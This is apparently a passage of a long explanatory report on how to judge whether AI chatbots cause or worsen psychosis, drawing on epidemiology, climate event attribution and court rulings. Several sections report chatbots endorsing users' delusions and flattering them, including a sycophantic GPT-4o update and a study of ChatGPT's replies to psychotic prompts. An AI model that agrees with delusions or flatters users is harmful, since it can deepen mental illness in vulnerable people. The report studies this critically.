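Another approach is to compare the same person at different times. This controls for everything about the person that stays constant, such as genes, childhood and an earlier psychotic episode. It works best when the exposure comes and goes and the harm is sudden. For example, researchers could take people who attempted suicide and compare their chatbot use in the 24 hours before the attempt with their use on the same weekday in each of the previous four weeks.

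A simple before-and-after comparison is much weaker. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues, 2026) measured changes in users of Ash, a mental health chatbot, over their first four weeks. People often start looking for help when they feel worst, and many would feel better a month later anyway. This effect may also explain why people who started the MIT trial with high loneliness scores tended to finish with lower ones.

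Comparing a person with themselves at different times doesn't control for other causes that change over the same period. The invented man's sleep and state of mind were changing during the same ten weeks as his chatbot use, so comparing his later weeks with his earlier ones wouldn't separate their effects from the chatbot's. His delusions also built up gradually, so there is no clear moment of onset to compare with other times.

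### Negative controls

A negative control is a comparison in which the suspected cause cannot be responsible, so any link must come from something else. For chatbots, the control could be watching videos late at night. Videos don't agree with a viewer's ideas about his neighbours, but they attract some of the same sleepless and isolated people. If heavy viewers had as much psychosis as heavy chatbot users, lost sleep or early illness would be a more likely explanation than anything the chatbot said.

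Researchers can also check whether people who became heavy chatbot users already had more hospital admissions than others before they started. If they did, the two groups were different from the outset, since chatbot use that begins in June cannot have caused an admission in March of the same year.

The Tennessee records contain a rough control of this kind. *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, an earlier version of the study, reports 28 patients who had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use, and another 28 whose chatbot use had apparently worsened their psychosis. A delusion about AI is therefore poor evidence that using AI caused it.

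Of the patients with apparent chatbot harm, 61 per cent were in their first episode of psychosis, compared with 29 per cent of those who had delusions about AI but no apparent chatbot harm. People new to psychosis may be more vulnerable to chatbots. But doctors also take a fuller history from new patients, so they may be more likely to record their chatbot use.

### Model updates, outages and retirements

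Companies sometimes change or withdraw a chatbot on a date that users did not choose. Users' distress doesn't determine the timing, so these changes work as natural experiments. Researchers still need a comparison group, because seasons and news coverage also affect people.

Suppose a developer releases a more agreeable model in one country in June and in a similar country in September. Between spring and summer, psychosis admissions per 100,000 users rise from 20 to 26 in the first country and from 21 to 22 in the second. Subtracting the second increase from the first gives an estimated effect of 5 extra admissions per 100,000 users. This estimate is sound only if admission rates in the two countries would have changed by the same amount without the new model.

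OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 is a similar case, but without a comparison country. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analysed 185 reports of harm and found that many of the problems began between April and September 2025. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, so it alone is a poor explanation for a six-month cluster. OpenAI also introduced memory across conversations that April, and the number of users was growing.

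Do and colleagues looked at what happens when companies take something away. They collected 30 disruptions to AI companions between February 2023 and May 2026, including shutdowns, age limits and the withdrawal of GPT-4o. For 19 of them, they measured distressed language on Reddit forums devoted to the product. Their model can be written in words:

Distress on a given day = usual level + existing trend + changes on unrelated forums + jump at the disruption + change in trend afterwards

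The unrelated forums were about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa. After a typical disruption, the odds that a post or comment contained anxious language rose by 10.1 per cent, and the odds of suicidal language by 11.5 per cent. The estimate for suicidal language ranges from a 1 per cent fall to a 25 per cent rise, so an increase is likely but not certain. Disruptions that removed something users relied on for the relationship had a larger effect on suicidal language than milder ones.

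The selection of events probably exaggerates these effects. Do and colleagues included a disruption only if users lost access altogether or there was a documented negative reaction to it. The study also counts posts, and upset users may post more often after a change while contented ones say nothing. Even if the effects are real, they concern losing a companion. A developer could cite them as evidence that its product was helping people, and a claimant as evidence that it had made people dependent.

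Outages are better suited to studying immediate effects. If chatbots keep people awake, users should sleep longer on a night when the service is down. An outage of a few hours would reveal little about delusions that develop over weeks.

### How smoking became an established cause of lung cancer

Researchers linked smoking to lung cancer without assigning people at random to smoke. In 1950, Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill compared 649 men with lung cancer in English hospitals with 649 male patients who had other illnesses. Only 2 of the men with lung cancer were non-smokers, compared with 27 of the others. Doll and Hill then followed about 40,000 British doctors and found that deaths from lung cancer rose with the number of cigarettes smoked.

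The statistician Ronald Fisher, who advised the tobacco industry, objected that a gene might make people both want to smoke and develop cancer. In 1959, Jerome Cornfield and colleagues showed that if smokers have nine times the cancer risk of non-smokers and smoking has no effect on that risk, the hidden cause must be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. Nobody could find a plausible cause that met this condition.

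By the same reasoning, a risk ratio of 2 for chatbots would be much less convincing. A hidden cause would need to be only twice as common among heavy users to explain it, and early illness could easily meet that condition.

In 1965, Hill listed nine considerations for judging whether an association is causal. One is whether a plausible mechanism exists, and there is some direct evidence of one for chatbots. Psychiatric News' *ChatGPT unwittingly reinforces users psychotic ideations* reports on a study by Elaine Shen and colleagues, who gave psychotic prompts to several versions of ChatGPT. Every version produced inappropriate or only partly appropriate replies at a rate the researchers considered unacceptable in a clinical setting.

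| Consideration | Smoking and lung cancer | Chatbots and psychosis |
|---|---|---|
| Strength: is the difference in risk large? | Smokers had about ten times the risk | The hospital record studies give no risk ratio |
| Consistency: do different studies agree? | Dozens did, in several countries | Danish and American doctors describe similar cases, but without comparison groups |
| Specificity: is the link to one particular harm? | Lung cancer stood out, though smoking also causes other diseases | Reports also cover mania, suicidal thoughts and eating disorders |
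| Temporality: did the exposure come first? | Usually by decades | Often the symptoms came first |
| Gradient: does more exposure bring more harm? | Yes | Unknown for psychosis; in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, moderately warm models produced the most attachment |
| Plausibility: is there a credible mechanism? | Tobacco smoke contains substances that cause cancer | Chatbots sometimes endorse delusions |
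| Coherence: does it fit the other known facts? | Lung cancer deaths rose some decades after cigarette sales | A large effect should eventually raise national admission rates |
| Experiment: does removing the exposure help? | Risk fell among people who gave up | Patients who stopped were usually also receiving treatment |
| Analogy: do similar exposures cause similar harms? | Soot causes cancer in chimney sweeps | People sometimes adopt a close companion's delusions |

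Hill did not require any fixed number of his considerations to be met. Only timing is logically necessary, because a cause can't come after its effect. For chatbots, it matters a lot whether the claim is that the chatbot caused the symptoms or that it worsened them. In most of the Tennessee cases, the symptoms began before the chatbot use, so the chatbot could only have made them worse.

The claim that chatbots can worsen existing delusions is better supported than the claim that they can cause psychosis in healthy people. The first claim fits the order of events and has a plausible mechanism, and doctors in two countries have described the effect independently. The evidence for new psychosis in healthy people is mainly a few case reports and the three Tennessee patients whose symptoms the chatbot apparently brought on.

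The content of the delusions offers a further hint. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* found grandiose delusions, such as having a special mission, 1.7 times as often as paranoid or persecutory ones. Persecutory delusions are normally more common in psychosis, and flattery from chatbots could explain the reversal. But the cases came from reports rather than a representative sample, and a man who announces a great discovery may be more likely to attract attention than one who quietly fears his neighbours.

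*The Parallel Consultation*, a review of patients' use of language models, concludes that it cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. Østergaard acknowledges that his study doesn't prove causation either, but he thinks doctors know enough to call chatbots risky for people with severe mental illness. A psychiatrist can reasonably advise a patient to stop using a chatbot on weaker evidence than a scientist would need to conclude that chatbots cause harm.

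### What only the companies know

Developers have the kinds of records that would help reconstruct the invented man's ten weeks, and they have them for all their users, including those who stayed well. They can see how long people talk and how often the chatbot agrees with them, which outside researchers have to guess. They also know who received a new feature first. When a company releases a feature to a random selection of users, it has already done the randomisation for a trial, with far more people than any university could recruit. For example, the companion app Chai experimentally limited its visible chat history to 14 days.

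OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 in October 2025 reduced undesirable replies in difficult mental health conversations by 65 per cent. It did not report whether fewer users showed signs of psychosis afterwards. It could estimate this from its own data, preferably by comparing users who received the update early with users who received it later. It would have to use the same detection method throughout, because it warns that changes to its definitions may prevent future rates from being compared with past ones.

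A proper study has to link developers' chat logs with health service records, because developers usually don't know which users were hospitalized and health services don't have the logs. This requires patients' consent and strict protection of their privacy. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), and Stanford plan to compare patients' chat logs with their treatment records, according to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. This could show whether heavy use came before or after the first symptoms. To find out whether heavy use raised the risk, the researchers would also need logs from similar people who never became ill, and a hospital has no list of those people.

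## How climate science attributes a single weather event

Event attribution is the branch of climate science that estimates how much human-caused warming changed the likelihood or intensity of a single weather event. The whole atmosphere has warmed, so scientists cannot compare a heatwave in Paris with one in a similar city that greenhouse gases never reached. Instead, they simulate the missing comparison.

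### Myles Allen's question

In January 2003, as Thames floodwater rose towards his kitchen door in Oxford, the climate scientist Myles Allen heard a Met Office representative say on the radio that it was impossible to attribute the flood to past greenhouse gas emissions. Allen then asked in the journal *Nature* whether that would always be impossible or was only impossible for now (Tandon 2024, *Q&A*). He called the article *Liability for climate change*, so he was already thinking about lawsuits.

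According to *Pathways and pitfalls in extreme event attribution*, Allen proposed asking how climate change had affected the probability of the event. Asking whether warming caused the flood does not give a useful answer, because the Thames flooded long before anyone burned much coal. Allen's question requires comparing two probabilities. Climate scientists write p1 for the probability of the event in today's climate and p0 for its probability in a world without human-caused warming.

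### How a study works

Scientists first define the event by choosing what to measure, over what area, for how long, and above what threshold. A heatwave might be the hottest three-day average over northern France. A drought is harder to define, because it could mean too little rain, dry soil or low rivers. Tandon describes one study that measured a South American drought by soil moisture, because crops had failed, and another that measured a drought in Madagascar by rainfall.

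They then estimate p1 from weather records. Counting past cases isn't enough, because a 1-in-100-year event may appear in the records only once or never. The scientists take the hottest day of each year, fit a curve that describes how such extremes are distributed, and let the curve shift as the planet warms. The curve gives the return period, the average time between events this severe. World Weather Attribution, an international group that publishes studies within days or weeks of an event, calculated a return period of 1,000 years for the heat of 19 July 2022, when the UK first passed 40°C.

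For p0, they shift the same curve back to pre-industrial global temperatures. They also run climate models of both worlds. Suppose a model produces 10,000 summers with today's greenhouse gases and 10,000 with pre-industrial levels, and that the temperature passes the threshold in 100 of the first set and 20 of the second. The event then has a probability of 1 in 100 now and 1 in 500 without warming:

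Probability ratio = p1 ÷ p0 = 0.01 ÷ 0.002 = 5

Fraction of attributable risk = 1 − p0 ÷ p1 = 1 − 0.2 = 0.8

Climate scientists call the risk ratio a probability ratio. Their fraction of attributable risk has the same formula as the excess fraction in epidemiology, which is the share of cases among the exposed beyond those expected without the exposure. Over 500 years of today's climate, five such heatwaves would occur on average, instead of one without warming. Four of the five are extra, so the fraction is 0.8, but nobody can tell which four. It is a separate question whether 0.8 is also the probability that warming caused this particular heatwave.

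With only twenty simulated heatwaves, the ratio could be anywhere from about 3 to 8, and the fraction from 0.68 to 0.88, by chance alone, even if the model is perfect. Errors in the model would add to this uncertainty, so the scientists test each model against real weather and discard those that can't reproduce the usual size and frequency of local extremes. They combine the remaining models' results with the estimate from weather records and report a range.

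Attribution studies are sometimes inconclusive. World Weather Attribution could not find an effect of climate change on rainfall in its study of the 2022 drought in the Sahel. Friederike Otto, one of the group's founders, said that the data might be poor, the team might have chosen the wrong measure, or there might be no effect, and that she could not tell which.

### The European heatwaves of 2003 and 2026

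In the summer of 2003, a few months after Allen's flood, Europe was so hot that an estimated 20,000 more people died than usual. Allen and two colleagues, including Peter Stott of the Met Office, did the first formal attribution study on that summer. They set the threshold at 1.6°C above the average summer of 1961 to 1990, because 2003 was the first summer on record to exceed that. They compared simulations with and without human influence and concluded in 2004 that human influence had very likely at least doubled the risk of such a summer, so that the fraction of the risk attributable to it was at least 0.5.

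Results have since become much more dramatic. *Fossil fuel emissions have rapidly worsened European heatwaves* (2026), World Weather Attribution's rapid study of the June 2026 heatwave, called it the most severe ever recorded over the region and found that such temperatures would have been virtually impossible in June in the climate of 1976. Bernama (2026) reports that a similar heatwave in 1976 would have been 3.5°C cooler, and that the hot nights were about 100 times more likely than in 2003 and the daytime peaks about 10 times more likely.

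Those ratios use the climates of 1976 and 2003 as baselines, so they leave out the effect of warming between pre-industrial times and those years. Using night rather than day temperatures also changes the ratio tenfold for the same heatwave. One possible reason is that night temperatures vary less from year to year, so the same warming takes them further outside their usual range.

Accounts of the study give different figures. St. John (2026), of the Associated Press, reports that the heat was 200 times more likely than 20 years earlier, while ClimaMeter (2026), a separate attribution project, cites the study as finding that the nights were more than 100 times more likely than in 2003. Doubling the ratio from 100 to 200 only raises the fraction of attributable risk from 0.99 to 0.995. When p0 is close to zero, a tiny change in it can double the ratio, so the ratio is a poor number to argue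 over.

### Taking the event as given

In the storyline approach, scientists take the event as given and estimate how much warming changed its severity, rather than how often such an event happens. They identify the conditions that produced it, such as the pattern of winds or the dryness of the soil, and simulate the same event with those conditions in a cooler world. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Reed and Wehner studied Hurricane Ian by keeping the broad weather pattern fixed and changing the sea temperature and humidity. They found that Ian's rainfall was 18 per cent higher than it would have been in a pre-industrial climate.

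*A Common Framework for Approaches to Extreme Event Attribution* warns that the answer depends very much on how scientists frame the question. Suppose a heatwave is 8°C hotter than normal, of which warming contributed 1.6°C. Suppose also that in this region each extra degree makes a heatwave about 2.7 times rarer:

p1 ÷ p0 ≈ 2.7 ^ (degrees added by warming) = 2.7 ^ 1.6 ≈ 5

Warming then accounts for 20 per cent of the excess heat and 80 per cent of the risk. An oil company could correctly quote the first figure, and a claimant the second. Scientists disagreed in this way about the Russian heatwave of 2010. Randall Dole and colleagues concluded that the heat was mainly natural, while Stefan Rahmstorf and Dim Coumou found an 80 per cent chance that the heat record would not have been broken without warming. *Reconciling two approaches to attribution of the 2010 Russian heat wave* (Otto and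 colleagues, 2012) showed that both findings could be right, because one was about temperature and the other about probability.

Storylines are most useful for events too extreme for the usual statistics. In June 2021, temperatures in parts of the Pacific Northwest beat local records by more than 6°C. Nicholas Leach, an Oxford researcher, told Tandon that statistical models can give such an event a probability of zero both with and without warming, so no ratio between the two can be calculated. He and his colleagues used a weather forecasting model instead. They started it three days before the peak, so that it closely reproduced the real heatwave, and ran it again with the influence of warming removed. They also started it months earlier, which let the weather develop differently and made the result more like that of a probability study.

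Leach's team found that warming had made the heatwave 1.3°C hotter and eight times more likely. World Weather Attribution's rapid study had found it about 2°C hotter and at least 150 times more likely. The teams were much closer on temperature than on probability because one extra degree multiplies the odds of such a heatwave.

Leach's method resembles replaying a chatbot conversation from the log, except that his model simulates the heat itself, while a chatbot replay reproduces only the reply and not what happened afterward.

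### Whether a storyline is evidence about one person

An opposing expert challenged the storyline approach in *Juliana v. United States*, in which 21 young people sued the American government over harm from climate change. One of them, Nathan, lived in Fairbanks, Alaska, and blamed warming for thawing permafrost and wildfires near his home. The climate scientist Kevin Trenberth used the storyline approach to support the plaintiffs' claims. The government's expert, John Weyant, objected that Trenberth had made an "unsupported logical leap" from general findings to individual people, without separating the effects of climate change from those of local factors such as forest management.

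Lloyd and Shepherd (2021), in *Climate change attribution and legal contexts*, defend inferring a single case from a general claim as ordinary deduction. Someone who knows that every apple in a basket is red can take one out without looking and know it is red. They also argue that forest management is not a confounder here, because it affects how much damage warming does but doesn't create a false link between warming and the damage.

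The apple argument works only if all the apples are red, meaning that climate change contributed to every event of the kind in question. This is nearly true of permafrost thaw, which happens as the ground warms. The argument is weaker for wildfire. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change assessment that Lloyd and Shepherd cite finds with medium confidence that fires have become more frequent, but Nathan's fire could still be one that would have happened without climate change. The courts dismissed *Juliana* on unrelated grounds before a trial could test the argument.

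Other climate scientists, who support the probability method, worry that storyline studies exaggerate the effects of climate change. *Overstating the effects of anthropogenic climate change?* (García-Portela and Maraun, 2023) examines this criticism. Suppose warming adds 10 per cent to the rain from any given storm but makes storms of that kind a third less common. A storyline study would find that warming made a flood from one of these storms worse, while a probability study might find that warming made such floods rarer. Leach, by contrast, says that probability studies often miss a real effect because their models simulate wind patterns poorly.

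### From the weather to the harm

Courts compensate people for deaths and damage, so researchers must also estimate how much harm the higher temperatures caused, usually from how many more people die in a particular city for each extra degree. Dann Mitchell and colleagues did this for London in 2003 and attributed 64 of the city's estimated 315 heatwave deaths to climate change. That is only about a fifth, even though human influence had at least doubled the risk of such a hot summer, because people would still have died in a cooler one.

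A team studying Hurricane Harvey, which flooded Houston in 2017, estimated the fraction of attributable risk for the rainfall at about three-quarters, multiplied it by $90 billion of damage, and attributed $67 billion to climate change. They assumed that a storm with rainfall just below the chosen threshold would have done no damage. Some of the team later warned that the fraction describes a class of events and is not generally suitable for estimating how much humans contributed to one event's damage. A lawyer who multiplied a settlement by an excess fraction for chatbots would make a similar mistake if a milder relapse would still have put the man in hospital for a week.

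Even the death count can be uncertain. ClimaMeter notes that the World Health Organization had linked more than 1,300 excess deaths to the 2026 heatwave by 28 June, and that a preprint put the toll at 20,000.

### Blaming a named company

In 2025, two papers in *Nature* extended the causal chain back to individual companies. In one, *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability*, Christopher Callahan and Justin Mankin simulated the climate with all historical emissions and then without those of one company, including emissions from the fuel its customers burned. They used the difference to estimate how much hotter extreme days became in each region, and then how much economic growth was lost as a result. They attributed $28 trillion of losses between 1991 and 2020 to 111 companies, and between $791 billion and $3.6 trillion to Chevron alone.

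Yann Quilcaille and colleagues, in *Systematic attribution of heatwaves to the emissions of carbon majors*, analysed 213 heatwaves between 2000 and 2023. They traced about half of the heatwaves' increase in intensity since 1850–1900 to the emissions of 180 fossil fuel and cement producers. Depending on the producer, each one's emissions alone were enough to make possible between 16 and 53 heatwaves that would have been virtually impossible in a pre-industrial climate.

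The early part of this chain is strong, because a tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate whoever emits it. Scientists can therefore subtract one company's emissions without tracing where they went. The estimates of economic damage are much less certain, as the range for Chevron suggests. Researchers also have to choose whom to hold responsible for each tonne. Callahan and Mankin attribute it to the company that extracted the oil, but they could just as easily have chosen the airline that burned the oil or the passenger who bought the ticket. AI developers, deployers and users can have the same argument about responsibility, but they have no common unit of exposure like the tonne.

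### How confident climate scientists are

In July 2026, the US National Academies, which advise the American government on science, published their first assessment of the field in ten years. Their press release, *The Science of Extreme Event Attribution* (2026), reports the highest confidence for extreme heat and cold, and for large-scale heavy rain. These events depend fairly directly on air temperature. Confidence is lowest where records are short and for small, fast-developing events such as thunderstorms and tornadoes, which most global models can't simulate.

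VX News' *National Academies of Science, Engineering, and Medicine Attributes Extreme Weather* describes the full ranking. Droughts, tropical cyclones and wildfires are in the middle, followed by extreme snow and ice and by storms outside the tropics. The ranking also plots confidence about specific events against understanding of how climate change affects that type of event. Confidence about specific events is lower for every type, including heat. In the terms used for the chatbot case, climate scientists are surer of general causation than of specific causation, even though they have physics and a century of measurements to work with.

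Scientists can be more confident about how climate change affects storms and fire weather in general than about its role in a specific hurricane or wildfire. Inside Climate News' *As Climate Extremes Collide, Attribution Science Evolves* reports that the chair of the assessment committee, James Hurrell, listed tropical storm intensity and dangerous fire weather among the areas of high confidence. Eos, a science magazine, reports low confidence in attributing specific hurricanes and wildfires. For example, hot, dry and windy days are becoming more common, but a particular fire also needs a spark, and neglect of the forest may have contributed.

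### The critics

Critics can challenge how the event is defined. Scientists choose the area and the number of days after they have seen the weather, and drawing the boundary tightly around the hottest places makes the event look rarer. World Weather Attribution responds that it follows a peer-reviewed method published in advance and chooses definitions that reflect the harm people suffered. This limits its freedom to choose but does not remove it, as the tenfold gap between days and nights in 2026 shows. Publishing results for several definitions would be a better answer.

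The results also depend on the model. *美NASEM发布报告称“极端事件归因”科学领域快速发展* (文 2026) relays a report in *Science* about a 2025 comparison of studies of the Pacific Northwest heatwave. Some methods made it a 1-in-1,000-year event and others a 1-in-50-year event. That is a twentyfold disagreement about p1 alone, and p0 must also be estimated. The National Academies recommend applying several methods to the same event. Otto replies that nobody should expect certainty, and that people who say smoking causes cancer also mean that it makes cancer much more likely. Her comparison supports the claim that warming makes heatwaves more likely, but it doesn't help anyone choose between estimates of 8 times and 150 times more likely. The errors don't all favour claimants. The climate scientist Michael Mann thinks the models almost certainly underestimate the effect of climate change on persistent summer extremes.

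Roger Pielke Jr., of the conservative American Enterprise Institute, goes further and questions in *Is Single Extreme Event Attribution Even Possible?* whether scientists can attribute single events at all. He also alleges there that members of the National Academies committee had conflicts of interest. He called the committee's work "institutionalized stealth advocacy in support of climate litigation". Alice Hill, a former federal prosecutor who worked on climate policy under President Obama, replies that the critics want to keep the science out of court to protect fossil fuel companies. The pressure has had some effect. Two people left the committee, according to Eos, and the body that trains federal judges withdrew a chapter on climate science from its manual.

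Pielke is right that litigation has been part of the field's purpose since Allen's article. That is a reason to check the work, but not all of the results favor claimants. World Weather Attribution found that climate change played "no more than a small part" in Madagascar's food crisis in 2021, and blamed mainly poverty, poor infrastructure and dependence on rain-fed farming. About three-quarters of the extremes in Tandon's count of published studies were more intense or more likely because of climate change. But scientists tend to study disasters that people already suspect are linked to warming, so that share is weak evidence about extreme weather in general.

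### Two lawsuits that have not settled the question

Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a farmer and mountain guide, lives below a glacial lake in the Peruvian Andes and feared that melting ice would make the lake flood his house. In 2015, he sued the German energy company RWE for 0.47 per cent of the cost of protecting his town, matching the company's estimated share of historical industrial emissions. In May 2025, the Higher Regional Court in Hamm held that a large emitter can in principle be liable under German property law for a danger its emissions create, even on another continent. The court dismissed his claim because the evidence indicated that the chance of a flood reaching his house in the next 30 years was about 1 per cent.

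The judges found no sufficient danger to the house, so they did not go on to decide whether RWE's emissions had contributed to one. *Lliuya v. RWE* therefore helps later claimants on the law, but the court did not test the attribution science.

An American case has stalled at an even earlier stage. The city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sued ExxonMobil and Suncor in 2018 over the local costs of climate change. The US Supreme Court's *Suncor Energy, Inc. v. Commissioners of Boulder County* (2026) sets out the issues now before the court: whether federal law rules out such claims under state law, and whether it has jurisdiction to hear the case yet. Neither issue requires the justices to decide what caused any harm in Boulder.

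The US Supreme Court heard Boulder's case against the oil companies on 5 October. Drugmand (2026), in *Big Oil And Boulder, Colorado Face Off At US Supreme Court*, reports that several justices doubted the companies' broadest argument, that the structure of the Constitution alone prevents a state from applying its law to pollution from elsewhere. Justice Jackson thought this argument came close to a test of causation, which the Colorado courts could examine through the evidence. Boulder's lawyer argued that the case was about deception by the companies, not emissions. According to the Climate Litigation Database, Justice Alito has withdrawn from the case, so the court could split 4–4, which would let the case continue in Colorado. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond expects a decision before July 2027.

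### Which AI harms could use this method

The National Academies' reasons for low confidence suggest what to look for in AI cases. Event attribution needs a long record of the harm, a usable model of the world without the suspected cause, and an exposure that is stable or at least measured as it changes. Heatwaves meet all three conditions, but AI harms vary in which ones they meet.

| Harm | Long record | World without the AI system | Exposure |
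|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes involving driverless cars | Decades of crashes and miles driven | Human drivers on the same roads | Software changes, but the cars log it |
| Fraud with cloned voices | Years of fraud reports, though many victims stay silent | An earlier trend, which other changes also affect | Victims often can't tell whether a voice was fake |
| One user's suicide | Good national statistics, but only one such person | No model of that person | Changes with every conversation |

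Crash rates are the closest AI parallel to heatwaves. In an invented example, a driverless fleet has 100 injury crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had 200. The probability ratio is 0.5, so the cars have prevented harm overall. But 6 of the fleet's crashes were with stationary lorries, and human drivers would have had only 2 such crashes. For this kind of crash, the ratio is 3 and the excess fraction is 0.67. The manufacturer will want to count all crashes, while an injured passenger will want to count only those with stationary lorries. If the passenger alleges that the software fails to recognise stationary vehicles, the narrower count fits the claim better. But the manufacturer could fairly object if the passenger's expert had tried 20 categories and reported only the worst one. A regulator could prevent this by setting the categories before the crashes happen.

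Fraud is harder because p0 comes from a forecast. Suppose a country had 1,000 reports of impersonation fraud a month before cheap voice cloning arrived, and 1,900 a year later. If fraud had been growing by 2 per cent a month, it would have reached about 1,270 without voice cloning, and the excess fraction is a third. If it had been growing by 4 per cent a month, it would have reached about 1,600, and the excess fraction is less than a sixth. The two sides could argue indefinitely about which earlier months to base the forecast on. Even so, the number of reports is large enough to study, and banks could narrow the range by recording which calls used a synthetic voice.

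This method doesn't work for a single suicide. Climate scientists can simulate one summer thousands of times because the same laws of physics apply in every run, but nobody has equations that describe how a particular person would have felt on a particular night if a chatbot had answered differently. Researchers might one day estimate the ratio of suicide risk with and without the chatbot for a class of users, but they would still need a model of the individual to estimate the chatbot's effect on one person.

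The invented man's case has the same weakness, because its result also depends on how the event is defined. The ratio of 2, which compares using the chatbot with using no chatbot, counts only admissions within ten weeks. Suppose the chatbot only brings forward relapses that were coming anyway, so that over a full year 300 in 10,000 such men would go into hospital with or without it. The ratio for the year is then 1, even though the chatbot made some of these men ill months earlier.

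A storyline would also be hard to apply to his case. An investigator could take his earlier episode, cannabis use and poor sleep as given, and ask how much worse the chatbot made the relapse, but holding sleep fixed would hide any harm the chatbot did by keeping him awake. Reed and Wehner could also use known physics to work out how much more rain a warmer sea would give Hurricane Ian. There is no comparable rule for how much more firmly a man believes his neighbours are plotting against him after a chatbot agrees, so an expert for either side could supply a figure that the other side could not check by calculation.

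## What a raised risk says about one case

Suppose researchers ran the study the invented man's sister needs. For a year they followed heavy chatbot users, along with non-users who at the start had slept as badly, used the same drugs and been ill as often. They counted 30 hospital admissions for delusions per 100,000 heavy users and 20 per 100,000 non-users. These rates are invented, because the existing studies of chatbots and psychosis give no risk ratio. His sister would then know that heavy use raises the risk, but not whether it put her brother in hospital.

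### From two rates to one third

Risk ratio = 30 ÷ 20 = 1.5

Excess fraction = 1 − 1 ÷ 1.5 = 1/3

Without the chatbot, the heavy users would have had 20 admissions per 100,000, so 10 of their 30 admissions are extra. If nothing distinguishes the 30 patients from one another, the man has a one-in-three chance of being among the extra ten. This treats the excess fraction as a probability of causation, the probability that an exposed person who was harmed would have escaped the harm without the exposure.

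At a risk ratio of 2, half the cases are extra, and above 2, more than half are. American civil courts generally ask whether a claim is more likely than not to be true, so a ratio above 2 appears to meet that standard. A federal court in California reasoned this way in *Cook v. United States*, a 1982 ruling about people who developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, after a swine flu vaccination. According to the ruling, which the legal blog Tortini quotes in *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks*, a more than doubled risk meant a chance above 50 per cent that the vaccine was responsible for a given case, among cases with the same latency period (the time between vaccination and illness). In 1994, the first edition of the federal judges' manual on scientific evidence put the threshold at a relative risk above 2.0.

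Tortini reports that defence lawyers quickly embraced the manual's wording because it seemed to require a ratio above 2. That turned a sufficient condition into a necessary one. The rule can also work against defendants, such as those in crash cases who argue that the claimant would have escaped injury by wearing a seat belt. *Principles and Methods for Evidence-Based Quantification* gives an example in which 15 per cent of unbelted and 10 per cent of belted occupants are injured. The ratio is 1.5 and the excess fraction is 33 per cent, which is too low to support the defendant's argument.

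Dawid, Musio and Fienberg (2013), in *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality*, show that the necessary version of the rule is wrong. Under suitable conditions, the excess fraction is the lowest possible value of the probability of causation. A ratio above 2 then means that the probability is above 50 per cent, but the probability can also exceed 50 per cent when the ratio is below 2. For the invented man, one third is a minimum, and the true figure could be higher if the chatbot brought some relapses forward or protected some users.

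### Relapses that would have come later

The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins object that a yearly count misses harms that would have happened later anyway. Höfler (2005), in *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*, explains their argument by separating people who would never have had the disease without the exposure from people who would have had it later. The excess fraction can come close to the probability of causation only if few cases are in the second group.

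In the invented study, 20 of the 30 heavy users would have gone into hospital during the year anyway. Suppose the chatbot hastened 12 of those admissions by a few months. The chatbot would then have contributed to 22 of the 30, or 73 per cent, but the researchers would still count 30 and 20. The figure would be 33 per cent if the chatbot hastened none of the 20 admissions and 100 per cent if it hastened them all. Höfler points out that estimating the number of hastened cases would require a biological model of how the disease progresses, which researchers rarely have.

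*Years of Life Lost due to exposure* gives an extreme example with two exposed people and their unexposed twins. One exposed person dies during the study, and his twin dies later, but before the study ends. The other pair survive. Each group has one death, so the risk ratio is 1 and the excess fraction is zero, even though the exposure hastened the only death in the exposed group. *Epidemiological evidence in proof of specific causation* draws on Greenland's work to argue that a claimant needs a ratio above 2 only under restrictive biological assumptions.

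Tortini replies that these objections may be true, but the burden of proof remains on the claimant. Tortini also replies, in *ALI Reporters Are Snookered by Racette Fallacy* (2015), that researchers can calculate the risk ratio separately for different periods after first exposure. This is useful but solves only part of the problem. Suppose non-users have 5 admissions per 100,000 in each quarter of the year, and heavy use brings every relapse forward by three months. In the first quarter, heavy users have 10 admissions per 100,000, because the second quarter's relapses arrive early. After that they have 5 a quarter, the same as non-users, since each quarter loses five relapses to the one before and gains five from the one after. A study of the later quarters would find no effect, even though the chatbot had hastened every relapse in them. A study of the first quarter would help the invented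 man, who became ill after ten weeks, but not someone who became ill in month eight.

Hastening a relapse affects the minimum of one third only if the law treats an earlier relapse as a different harm, as the European Commission's draft guidance on incident reports arguably does.

### Users whom the chatbot protects

The probability of causation can exceed one third even if the chatbot hastens nothing. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, call it the probability of necessity, and work out the range in which it must lie when there is no confounding:

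Lowest value = (risk with exposure − risk without exposure) ÷ risk with exposure

Highest value = (risk with exposure, or chance of escaping harm without exposure, whichever is smaller) ÷ risk with exposure

For the invented rates:

Lowest value = (0.0003 − 0.0002) ÷ 0.0003 = 1/3

Highest value = 0.0003 ÷ 0.0003 = 1

Tian and Pearl prove that nobody can narrow this range without further data or assumptions. The range is wide because the two rates measure only the chatbot's net effect. Some people would go into hospital with or without the chatbot, some only with it, and some only without it, because it protects them. The 20 admissions among non-users include everyone the chatbot would have protected, and the 30 among heavy users include everyone it harmed. The number harmed must therefore exceed the number protected by 10, but the rates don't determine either number.

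| Protected by the chatbot, per 100,000 | Admitted either way | Admitted only because of the chatbot | Probability of necessity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 10 | 1/3 |
| 5 | 15 | 15 | 1/2 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 2/3 |
| 20 | 0 | 30 | 1 |

The answer is exactly one third only if the chatbot never protects anyone, an assumption that epidemiologists call "no prevention". This is reasonable for asbestos, which does not protect against disease, but doubtful for a chatbot, which might persuade one user to see a doctor and tell another that his neighbours really are signalling. In the invented replay, 93 per cent of the week-nine version's replies did not endorse the delusion, and some of those might have helped a different man.

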